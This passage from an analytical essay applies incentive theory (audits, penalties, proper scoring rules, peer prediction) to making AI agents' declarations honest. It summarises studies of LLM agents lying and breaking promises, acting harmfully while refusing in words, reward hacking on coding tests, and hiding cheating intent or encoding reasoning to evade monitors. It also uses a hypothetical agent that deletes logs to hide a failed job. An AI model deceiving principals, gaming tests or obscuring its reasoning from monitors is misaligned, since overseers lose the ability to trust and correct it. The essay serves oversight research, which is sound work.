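Hudson's own solution uses two or more forecasters and rewards each one with the difference between its score and the average score of the others. If one forecaster steers the principal towards a predictable action, the others' scores rise as well, so it gains nothing. Hudson proves that the principal chooses its preferred action in every equilibrium, assuming that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. On the server, two other models would forecast the effects of the agent's proposed commands. The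 agent would then have no forecasting score to influence its choice of command, but the forecasters might not know what it has learned about the directories.

Boeken and colleagues also suggest estimating the forecast's error directly, without the part of the loss that comes from chance. For a yes-or-no effect, the principal can do this by running the same command on two independent test copies. If the outcomes are *x*₁ and *x*₂, the agent loses

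(*r* − *x*₁)(*r* − *x*₂),

which averages (*r* − *q*)². An honest agent now loses nothing on average, however unpredictable the effect, so it has no reason to prefer predictable commands, and the principal can use a large scale without driving honest agents away. The two runs must be independent, though. If a hidden pointer makes both copies fail together, the formula becomes the ordinary quadratic rule again.

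## Whether penalties work on AI agents

In the calculations so far, the penalty *F* is a number that the agent wants to avoid. A fine leaves a taxpayer with less money, but it is less clear what a language model loses when every action it takes for a week goes to a reviewer. The possible penalties fall on different parties and work in different ways:

| Penalty | Who bears it | How it can change behaviour |
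|---|---|---|
| Lower reward in training | The model, because the developer changes it | Makes false declarations rarer in every later copy |
| Fewer permissions or closer checking in use | Mostly the principal, who gets less work done | Limits damage, and deters only an agent that knows the rule and takes it into account |
| A forfeited bond or legal liability | The company that operates the agent | Gives the company a reason to choose honest models and restrict them |
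| A threat in the prompt | Nobody, unless someone carries it out | Works like any other instruction |

### Training a model and influencing a finished one

In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If false declarations score lower on average than honest ones, training will tend to make them rarer. The honesty condition therefore applies here even if we assume nothing about what the model wants.

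Training can penalize only the lies that a model tells and an audit finds. Suppose a model lies in 100 of 10,000 training runs, and each lie is worth 10. In theory, a penalty of 90 with an audit rate of 0.132 deters lying as well as a penalty of 9,990 with an audit rate of 0.00133. Under the first policy, audits expose about 11 of the 100 lies. Under the second, there is a 90% chance that they expose none, in which case training rewards every lie. Many training methods also cap or rescale extreme scores, which weakens a huge penalty further. Becker's rare and severe punishments are therefore poorly suited to training.

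After training, a model's weights no longer change, so a penalty can influence it only through text it reads, such as a rule in its instructions or a note about an earlier suspension. An agent that starts each night with no memory of the night before will not learn from a suspension.

Models also differ in how they respond to such text. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, some agents received a file that described them as strict about rules and listed three occasions when they had resisted pressure. The file raised the share of decisions that followed the rules from 91% to 97% in one model but made no clear difference in the other two.

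Closer checking is useful even if it doesn't deter the agent, because a reviewer who sees every action can stop the next harmful one. In that case, the principal should decide how long to keep checking based on how likely the agent is to lie again, because the size of the gain from the lie matters only for deterrence.

A bond or legal liability fits the economic theory best, since a company does lose money. The company can also do a lot to prevent harm. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, and tools to carry them out. The models took harmful action in 13.6% of trials with neutral standing instructions, and in 2.8% when the instructions told them to consider requests carefully and refuse harmful ones. Liability would give operators a reason to write such instructions and avoid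 the worst models, but also a reason to hide false declarations, so an outside party should still choose the auditor.

Those instructions included no penalty, yet they reduced harmful actions by four fifths. A fine stated in a prompt may work the same way, by showing the model what the principal disapproves of. If so, the size of the fine may matter little.

### Declarations that agents can break freely

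Several experiments have measured how often agents break their word when they face no penalty for it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini competed for up to 40 turns. Each turn, an agent could build up its industry or its army and attack one neighbour to seize that neighbour's industry. It could also declare which neighbour, if any, it would attack next turn. The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with the moves that followed. When agents had no permission to lie, 44% of declarations did not match the next move, compared with 65% when the prompt said that lying was allowed.

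Most of the mismatches were threats that the agent did not carry out, or attacks on a different neighbour from the one it had named. Permission to lie doubled the share of declarations followed by an attack on a different neighbour, from 17% to 34%. Only 0.4% to 2% of all declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack. These broken promises are the closest equivalent to declaring "small effect" and then deleting the backups, because they hide harm, whereas empty threats exaggerate it. But if agents rarely promised peace, they may have broken a large part of those promises.

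Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, but an agent may have a good reason to change its plan after declaring it, such as calling off an attack because its target has armed itself. The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deliberate lying, because permission to lie gives an agent no obvious new reason to change its plans.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) used one-off games in which the prompt included a promise the model had supposedly made. Nine models broke 56.6% of these promises on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models had not chosen the promises, so the experiment measures how willing they were to keep them, but not whether they would make a promise sincerely.

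Breaking the promise was often sensible. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the players go. If every player has promised to go, a model does better by staying home, and this leaves nobody worse off. Models broke promises 73% of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. Most models usually did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. Written reasoning can leave things out, so this is only weak evidence that the models were unaware of it.

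A second experiment, in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), better separates lies from changes of plan. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When an agent broke its announcement, the researchers classed the break as premeditated if the private plan had already contradicted the announcement.

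In a game where diners split the bill equally, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements and had nearly always planned to. In a game where one player has to volunteer for a burdensome job, it had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke. In the other cases, it announced what it planned to do and then changed its mind. The prompt may have encouraged the agent to plan to break its word, because it required separate answers about what the agent would do and what it would say.

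The same model also behaved very differently from game to game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 62% in another.

Some agents became more honest without any penalty. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the dinner game together, both usually began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, but they were still ordering it, which left the whole table worse off. A penalty for mismatches could also make agents' announcements accurate without changing what they order.

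### Refusing in words while acting

Lumen-bench is closer to real agent software than these games, because its models use workplace tools. In 16,822 trials, a model made a tool call that could have changed something. An AI judge found that in 8.57% of these trials, or about 1,440, the model took the harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, the calls changed something in 69% of these cases.

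Many of these cases look more like confusion than deceit. The user had asked for the harmful action, so the model had no obvious reason to pretend to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, accounts for about 600 of the cases. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such tool calls. An objection can also be true, as when Qwen3-14B attempted a bribe while objecting that bribery was illegal.

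The rate is uncertain. In a sample of 83 Portuguese cases, a human reader agreed with only two thirds of the judge's labels of this kind. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a rate of about 13%, with a range from 5% to 24%. A program reading only the model's words would have recorded these cases as refusals, which matters more to an auditor than their cause.

### From games to deployed agents

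None of these rates is a good estimate of how often a clean-up agent would make a false declaration. Both experiments by Shi and colleagues told the models to maximize their own payoff. Bluffing is a normal part of many games, and the announcements went to rivals rather than to a principal who relied on them. In the workplace test in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents*, agents rarely broke their pledges to follow the rules, even under pressure.

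Deployed agents could also behave worse than the games suggest, especially if their training rewarded finishing the task and nobody checked how they did it. In the repeated games, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6% across models and games, so an average over games is a poor guide to any other setting. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems. A principal needs to measure false declarations on its own tasks, with its own instructions and tools.

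### How agents respond to sanctions

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added a manager that can punish agents. In their game, five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by 60% before the agents divide it equally. The manager sees each contribution and can take three tokens from an agent for every one it spends.

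Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of cases in groups without a manager and in 100% of cases in groups with one. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but it still broke 13% to 33% of its promises. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement can change what agents do without making them honest.

But in that comparison, only the groups with a manager could talk. When the researchers let agents talk without a manager, Grok's rate reached 95% and Qwen's 62%. Communication therefore seems to explain most of the improvement, and the threat of punishment may have added little.

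The researchers also varied who could see the punishments. When everyone saw who had lost tokens and why, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3 broke none of their promises. When even the punished agent did not learn who had punished it or why, they broke 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of their promises, respectively. DeepSeek V3 broke no promises in either condition, and Qwen broke about 21% in both.

These differences are too small to support strong conclusions. Each condition consisted of five games of 20 rounds, so a rate of 2% means at most ten messages, which could all come from one game. Results also varied a lot between runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in another with what appears to be the same set-up, without a manager or communication. The experiment also did not vary the size of the punishment or the chance of detection, so it does not test the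 honesty condition.

The trading experiment by Bańka and Chudziak varied both the audit rate and the penalty. They read the results as evidence of deterrence, but the trader behaved almost equally well even when no trades were audited. When it attached structured claims to its proposals, fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the limits at every audit rate from 0% to 100%.

Weakening the audits made no clear difference either. Audits that checked only one of the four claims never found a fault, while audits that checked all four found one 26% of the time. Yet 0.6% of approved trades broke the limits with the weak audits, compared with 1.0% with the full ones. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that the prospect of a spot check kept the trader honest throughout its report. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 rarely tried to get a bad trade approved. About half of the trades were designed to be close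 to the limits but within them, so the trader had no need to lie about those.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a rule that gives agents a reason to be honest without audits or fines. In their auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to it. The item was worth 90 to one agent, 65 to another and 40 to a third. Llama 4 Scout, as the first agent, bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one trial, with bids ranging from 75 to 100.

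Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a rule's guarantee of honesty does not automatically carry over to language models. But if the other two agents bid roughly what the item was worth to them, any bid from 75 to 100 would have won at the same price, so the smaller model lost nothing by being inexact. Llama 4 Scout may also have stated its value without working out that this was its best bid. Finding out would require running the same models in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, which makes it profitable to bid less than the item is worth.

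Models may also fail to respond to a penalty because they do not work out what it implies. This often happened in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* when the prompt did not spell out the payoffs. To deter a model that has already been trained, a principal should therefore state the consequences of a false declaration plainly, and not only describe the audit policy.

A direct test of the theory would give an agent on the server something to gain by lying, and vary the audit rate and the penalty separately. If the agent responds as the theory predicts, lies should become much rarer once *pd*(*G* + *F*) exceeds *G*. If it treats the penalty only as a sign of disapproval, any mention of a penalty should have about the same effect, whatever its size. The test must be large if lies are rare. It needs about 900 declarations in each condition to have an 80% chance of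 detecting a fall in the rate of lying from 5% to 2.5%.

### When penalties teach a model to disclose less

Penalties in training have a much clearer effect on behaviour, but not always the intended one. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. The model often stated its intention to cheat in the reasoning it wrote before acting. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

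The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor found cheating in the reasoning. A little of this training helped. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but learned to leave its intention out of the reasoning, which made the monitor less useful.

A narrow penalty can have a similar effect. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) penalized a model for using particular words in its reasoning. The model replaced them with other words and kept solving the task in the same way.

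Leaving the reasoning out of the score does not fully solve the problem. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), Drori, Marks and colleagues penalized only the model's output after its reasoning, yet the reasoning still became less revealing. One cause is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too.

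These experiments concern reasoning, which a model may not write for any reader. A declaration is written for the principal, but training can change it in the same way. If a developer lowered training rewards when agents made disclosures like those of EPISTEME's agents, the agents would probably soon disclose less, whether or not they stopped cheating.

### Scoring the declaration apart from the action

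OpenAI has tried rewarding honest reports separately from answers. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 Thinking answer a request and then write a *confession* about whether it had followed its instructions. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn more by admitting the cheating.

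Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, so much of that honesty was probably there before training. If the judge cannot recognize an incomplete confession, the model can earn the full reward by admitting only what the judge would notice.

A confession comes after the action and a declaration before it, but the argument for separate scoring is the same. Suppose a developer penalizes an agent by *K* whenever it learns that the agent has cheated, and by a further *F* if the agent hid this in its declaration. An agent that discloses the cheating loses *K* for certain. One that conceals it loses *K* + *F*, but only if an audit finds out. Disclosure pays only if

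*pd*(*K* + *F*) ≥ *K*.

This is the honesty condition with *K* in place of *G*, because the agent now gains by lying only in that it avoids the penalty for the disclosed action. If *K* is 10, *F* is 90 and *d* is 0.8, the developer has to audit at least 12.5% of declarations. If there is no penalty for disclosed actions, any audit rate above zero is enough.

The developer can still penalize cheating if it detects the cheating without using the declaration, for example by running hidden tests or examining the file records. Suppose these checks expose cheating with probability *e*, whatever the agent declared. The agent then loses an average of *eK* whether it admits the cheating or conceals it. If it conceals the cheating, it loses a further *pdF* on average, so honesty is better for the agent however large *K* is.

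A drawback is that the developer has to ignore what it learns from a disclosure when it scores the action. If the other evidence finds only 60% of the cheating, an agent that admits to the remaining 40% keeps its reward for it. Kaplow and Shavell's argument about confessions is a reason against this, because if the penalty for a confessed offense is too low, an offender can profit by offending and then confessing. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the developer can do with the information. For instance, it can use a disclosure to repair a faulty test so that later models gain nothing from the same cheat.

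A principal that uses a finished model can act on declarations more freely. When the clean-up agent honestly declares that it wants to delete the backups, the reviewer can refuse without changing the model's weights. But if the developer later trains on records from the server and gives low scores to unfinished jobs, that training will penalize honest declarations that led to refusals. Leaving out the refused jobs does not solve this, because jobs approved on false declarations would still be in the records and earn high scores. Before training on the approved jobs, the developer has to audit enough of them, and penalize the lies it finds heavily enough, to satisfy the honesty condition.

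## Declarations that the evidence cannot settle

Penalties cannot deter a lie that leaves no trace, even if the agent responds to them exactly as the theory predicts. If the clean-up agent deletes a log to hide a failed job and declares that it is freeing disk space, the disk looks the same as it would if the declaration were true. Any rule that penalizes this agent would therefore penalize an honest one just as often.

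### How different the evidence must be

Most lies change the evidence at least a little. Suppose an audit of "deletes temporary files only" can end in three ways:

| What the auditor finds | Probability if the declaration is true | Probability if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| No changes elsewhere | 90% | 30% |
| An unexplained change elsewhere | 9% | 30% |
| A missing customer file | 1% | 40% |

The *total variation distance* measures how far apart the last two columns are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, which here is (60 + 21 + 39)/2 = 60 percentage points, or 0.6. The distance is 0 if true declarations and lies produce each finding equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same finding.

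The distance is also the largest value of *d* − *a* that any rule for interpreting the evidence can achieve. An auditor who treats the second and third findings as proof of a lie catches 70% of liars and wrongly accuses 10% of honest agents. The difference is 0.6, and no other rule achieves a larger one.

Now let the principal attach any penalty between 0 and *F* to each finding. Lying moves a probability equal to the distance from some findings to others, and each move can add at most *F* to what the agent loses. So lying raises the expected penalty by at most *F* times the distance. If the agent keeps its gain *G*, honesty requires

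*F* × distance ≥ *G*.

With *G* = 10 and *F* = 90, the distance between audits of true and false declarations must be at least 0.11 if the principal audits every declaration. If the principal audits only one in eight, the distance must be at least 0.89.

A more careful auditor, or a stronger AI model reading the same records, can use more of the distance, but only more evidence can increase it. Where the distance is zero, no audit schedule or penalty will make honesty the more rewarding choice for the agent. In Zhao's example, an agent leaves an email out of its own log, and the distance is zero for an auditor who reads only that log.

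A small distance can grow if the principal judges many declarations together. Suppose an agent declares a 0.9 chance of success when the true chance is 0.8. A single outcome gives a distance of only 0.1, which is slightly too little to deter a lie worth 10 if the penalty is limited to 90 per declaration. After 130 audited outcomes, the distance is about 0.9. A single penalty of up to 130 × 90 = 11,700 would then easily outweigh the 1,300 that the agent could gain by exaggerating every time. But with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an honest agent would lose an average of 4.5 per declaration. Pooling also doesn't help if the records would be the same whether or not the agent lied.

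Several common kinds of declaration fail this test unless the principal arranges in advance to collect evidence that an ordinary audit would not.

### Purposes

The missing log looks the same whatever the agent wanted, but what the agent wanted may affect how it behaves in other circumstances. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use such differences to define intention. Roughly, an agent acts in order to cause an outcome if some other action would suit it just as well if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy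 it.

In the log example, the principal can run the agent on test copies of the server that have plenty of free space from the start. An agent that deletes logs to free space then has no reason to delete the log, but an agent that is hiding a failed job still does. Suppose the first deletes the log in 10% of trials and the second in 90%. If the auditor runs five trials and goes by the majority, it will misjudge either agent less than 1% of the time. The distance is then 0.98, compared with zero on the original server.

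This test measures only whether behaviour changes, not what the agent believes or wants. Ward and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same result if the agent always chooses the best action, however its circumstances change, and switches only when another action is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be useful. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. It recommended the aspirin after the user added that an ambulance was on its way. This suggests that it had given the first answer to get the user medical help.

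Another example from Ward and colleagues shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations: GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A principal should therefore change the server itself where it can, because telling the agent that someone has already reported the failed job would draw its attention to that job.

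An agent may also have several reasons for an action, in which case guaranteeing one outcome may not change what it does. Ward and colleagues extend the definition to sets of outcomes, but ten possible outcomes already produce 1,023 sets to try.

Their definition leaves out side effects that the agent foresees but does not want. An agent that deletes a log only to free disk space is truthful when it says it is freeing space, even if it knows the deletion will also destroy the evidence of a failed job. The principal should therefore ask both why the agent is acting and what else it expects to happen.

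Repeated trials show what a model tends to do, but they don't establish why it deleted a particular log last night. The model may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is running in a test copy. For single past events, *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a retrospective analysis that generates variations on what happened and measures how much influence the agent had and how strongly its behaviour points to an intention. This requires a good model of the agent's surroundings, which is easier to build for a car approaching a pedestrian than for a busy server.

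### Effects compared with doing nothing

Suppose an agent restarts some services every night and declares after a month that this has cut outages by 20%. The records show how many outages there were, but not how many there would have been without the restarts. If the restarts began after an unusually bad month, outages would probably have fallen anyway.

The best remedy is to skip the restart on randomly chosen nights and compare the number of outages with and without it. If the server averages one outage per night without restarts, it takes about 350 nights with restarts and 350 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% reduction in outages. Collecting that much data would take nearly two years with one server, or a week with a hundred.

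Withholding a useful action does harm. If the restarts work, skipping them on those 350 nights causes about 70 extra outages. Skipping them on only one night in ten reduces this to about 43, but the comparison then needs about 2,100 nights in total, or three weeks for a hundred servers.

The agent must not choose the nights, or it could skip the restarts when trouble was likely anyway. It also should not have access to the servers that go without restarts, because it could cause outages there to make its own work look good. The experiment measures an average effect and cannot establish that last night's restart prevented an outage, so the principal should ask for declarations about the average effect of a repeated action. For an action that happens only once, such as moving a database, the nearest substitute is to try it on test copies.

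### Changes outside the record

Even an independent record cannot fully support the claim that "nothing else changed". Zhao points out that when two such records agree, an action could still have bypassed both. An agent that knows what the records cover can choose a method they miss. The auditor's chance of catching such an agent in a lie may therefore be zero, even if the records cover 95% of the ways to change the server.

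The remedy is to close the other paths, as EPISTEME's sandbox does by confining commands to the working directory. Even there, Bobadilla and colleagues compare files only before and after each call, so they would miss a file that a command only read, or one that it altered and then restored. Their records can support only the claim that nothing else in the directory was different when the command finished. An agent that has to work on a live server cannot be confined so tightly, so its declaration should name the places that the records cover.

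An unexpected change may also have another cause. The email missing from the agent's log in Zhao's example may have gone out by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving each agent its own account rules out the last possibility.

Missing records cause a similar problem. For another email in the example, the log that should have contained the approval was lost when the firm moved its storage. Zhao argues that because the approval may have existed, the auditor should leave the question open and report the lost log as a separate fault. But an agent that can delete logs would then have a reason to do so. A principal can remove that reason by penalizing the agent whenever a log it was responsible for is lost.

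### Information that leaks or stays

An agent that copies customer records leaves the originals unchanged, so comparing the files before and after won't show the copying. A log of everything the agent sent out will show an obvious leak, such as an email with the records attached. Subtler leaks are harder to detect because whether something is a leak depends on what the agent would have done if the records had been different.

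Suppose the agent publishes the sentence "412 files deleted". If the count would have been 411 without a customer named Smith, anyone who knows about the other 411 files can infer that Smith is a customer. But the auditor would see the same sentence if the count were 412 with or without Smith, and then nobody could infer anything about Smith from it.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general account of such claims. Most requirements for a program describe which runs are acceptable, so an auditor can check one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider show that secure information flow cannot be expressed this way, because it concerns how different runs relate to each other. They call a requirement on a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*.

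The principal therefore needs at least two runs. It can prepare two test copies of the server that differ only in the customer records, run the agent on both, and compare the outputs. A language model's output can vary even when its input is the same, so the principal has to repeat the runs and compare how often each output appears. If an agent leaks in 1% of runs, the principal needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak, assuming it would recognize the leak. An agent that leaks information about only one customer will pass every test that leaves that customer's record unchanged.

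For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes do better than testing. *Self-composition* treats two copies of a system as one larger system. The requirement that the two copies' public outputs always match then becomes a claim about single runs of the larger system, which existing tools can check. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* applies this method to a wide class of security requirements, using a language in which engineers describe industrial system designs. The method suits the harness much better than the language model inside it, because engineers can describe the harness precisely.

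The declaration "I have kept no customer data" has the same weakness. The principal can enforce it better than check it, by having the harness erase the agent's working memory after each job and block outgoing messages. The principal can also plant invented customers in the database. If one of their names turns up elsewhere, someone has leaked the records, although the name alone will not show who. Finding no such names does little to show that the agent kept no data.

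### "Never" and "eventually"

Some declarations have no date by which an auditor could settle them:

| Declaration | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| "I will never delete a customer record" | Yes, with one deletion | No |
| "I will eventually rebuild the search index" | No | Yes, once the index is rebuilt |
| "I will eventually retry every job that fails" | No, a waiting job may still get its retry | No, another job may fail |
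| "I will rebuild the search index by Friday" | Yes | Yes |

Computer scientists call a requirement that something bad never happens a *safety* property, and a requirement that something good eventually happens a *liveness* property. In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined liveness and proved that every requirement on single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. Clarkson and Schneider later proved the equivalent for hyperproperties, which are requirements on sets of runs.

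Later researchers asked which requirements are worth monitoring. A requirement is commonly called *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some finite series of further events could confirm or refute it. The promise to retry every failed job is not monitorable, because no finite record could do either.

An agent that promises to do something eventually can put it off forever without penalty, so a principal should accept such a promise only if it has a deadline. A program can reject promises that have no deadline before the agent acts.

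If an agent promises never to do something, the principal can limit the promise to a set period, penalize any breach, and estimate how often breaches occur. An auditor who checks 1,000 randomly chosen actions and finds no breach can be 95% confident that the breach rate is below 0.3%, provided that the audits would have caught any breach in those actions. The agent could still make the one deletion that matters, and the estimate applies only while the agent keeps doing the same kind of work.

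### Statements too vague to be false

A declaration such as "This will have minimal impact on customers" could be true of almost anything the agent does. If no finding would count against a declaration, the agent can make it regardless of what it plans to do.

Forecasts of environmental damage have long been too vague for evidence to settle. In the United States, federal agencies must publish a statement of the likely effects before they approve a large project. In the 1980s, Paul Culhane compared roughly 240 forecasts from 29 of these statements with what had happened. Most gave no number. Few were clearly wrong, in many cases because they were too vague to contradict. A principal that counted only refuted forecasts would have concluded that the forecasters were doing well.

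Zhao gives "Our agent is safe" as an example of a claim that fails before anyone reads a record, because it names no policy, period or evidence. Zhao also rewrites the claim that "a person approves every external email" so that an auditor can check it. The new version covers only emails with attachments sent in March, and counts a person's approval of a whole batch as approval. This claim is narrower, and an agent that chose the wording could leave out what it wanted to hide. The principal should therefore write the template for declarations, and the agent should only fill in the numbers, places and dates. Anything that does not fit the template can go to the slow approval route.

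Some useful declarations cannot be put into a form that the evidence can settle. A person or AI model has to judge, for example, whether the agent left a directory tidy or wrote a report that "discloses no identifying information". The principal then needs to know whether that reviewer looked carefully and reported honestly, but has no correct answer to compare with the reviewer's verdict.

### Paying for opinions that nobody can check

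Paying two reviewers when they agree can reward dishonesty. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain why in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* and propose a method called *peer prediction* instead.

In their example, applied to the server, half of all clean-ups are good and half are bad. A reviewer likes a good one with probability 0.85 and a bad one with probability 0.45. If the first reviewer dislikes a clean-up, the chance that the second likes it is still 0.54, so a first reviewer who is paid for agreeing with the second can expect to earn more by reporting that they liked it.

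In peer prediction, the principal turns the first reviewer's report into a forecast of the second reviewer's report. The forecast chance that the second reviewer will report liking the clean-up is 0.71 if the first reports liking it and 0.54 if the first reports disliking it. The principal then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a reviewer who dislikes the clean-up has an expected score of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for pretending to like it. Honesty is therefore the best choice, as long as the other reviewer is honest.

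The difference is small, about 0.07 before rounding, so the principal has to multiply the scores by about 15 to deter a false report that is worth 1 to the reviewer. The principal also needs to know the probabilities, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past reviews.

Peer prediction works only if what one reviewer sees changes the odds of what the other will report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI assistance for research in economic theory, describes an attempt to reward honest grading with a score that was independent of what the grader had seen. The internal reviewer rejected it because a grader could do at least as well by giving the same grade every time. For the same reason, peer prediction cannot show why the clean-up agent deleted a log. A second agent that inspects the disk will report the same thing whatever the reason for the deletion, so its report adds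 nothing to the distance.

A more serious weakness is that honesty is only one of several equilibria. If the second reviewer reports liking everything, the first does best to do the same. Both then score −0.34 every time, while two honest reviewers average −0.63, so reviewers score higher by not looking at what they review. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adjusts the scoring so that the honest equilibrium scores higher than any other, but only for reports with two possible answers in a symmetric setting.

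Such improvements are limited when the principal does not know the probabilities. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that for a large class of methods, honesty can never earn reviewers a higher reward than certain equilibria in which everyone swaps the labels, such as reporting "good" for bad clean-ups and "bad" for good ones. Reviewers may also drift away from honesty without conspiring. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers reviewers who form a detailed impression but can report only "high" or "low", and who are rewarded for agreeing. Under mild conditions, small departures from the honest equilibrium grow until everyone gives the same answer.

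Reviewers can also coordinate on something superficial. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays by length or formatting, which they can judge at a glance. The paper proves that no method that uses only the reviewers' reports, without knowing the underlying probabilities, can guarantee that reviewing carefully and reporting honestly always earns the highest reward. Copies of one AI model could easily coordinate like this without communicating, because they probably react to the same superficial features.

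Gao and colleagues compare peer prediction with a simpler scheme. A trusted person checks a random share of the cases, and the principal rewards reviewers for agreeing with that person on those cases and pays a fixed amount for the rest. Each reviewer then does best by being honest, whatever the other reviewers do. Gao and colleagues prove that every applicable peer prediction method they knew of needs more trusted checks than this scheme, even though peer prediction also uses the other reviewers' reports. So if the principal has an engineer whose judgment it trusts, it should probably use the engineer's time for spot checks and leave peer prediction out.

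Peer prediction is more attractive when nobody can judge the work reliably, as may happen with very capable AI models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model predicts one model's answer with and without seeing another's. A model scores well if its answer makes the others easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. This is compatible with Kong and Schoenebeck's result, since another equilibrium may score just as high.

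In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model whose predictions determined the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge restored less. The method was also better at distinguishing honest from deceptive models when the expert was much weaker than those models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert cannot work out the answer alone and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

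Other results were weaker. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two of the four models were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two models were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. When one copy of a model was honest and another deceptive, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

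The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Whether a clean-up had "minimal impact" is probably more like a humanities question than a mathematics one, so principals should test the method on declarations they can check before relying on it for those they can't.

The main remedies for each kind of declaration are:

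| Kind of declaration | Why the evidence cannot settle it | Best partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: "to free disk space" | The same action can serve different aims | Change the circumstances on test copies and see whether the agent still acts |
| Comparison with doing nothing: "cut outages by 20%" | Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise | Withhold the action at random and compare averages |
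| Completeness: "nothing else changed" | The agent may have used a path that no record covers | Confine the agent, and limit the claim to what the records cover |
| Information: "revealed no customer data" | The answer depends on what other runs would have produced | Vary the secret on test copies, restrict what the agent can send, and plant invented records |
| No end date: "never" or "eventually" | A finite record cannot confirm the first or refute the second | Set a period or a deadline |
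| Vagueness: "minimal impact" | Almost any result is compatible with it | Require numbers, places and dates, and spot-check the opinions of reviewers on the rest |

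## Declarations checked too late or beyond the reach of a penalty

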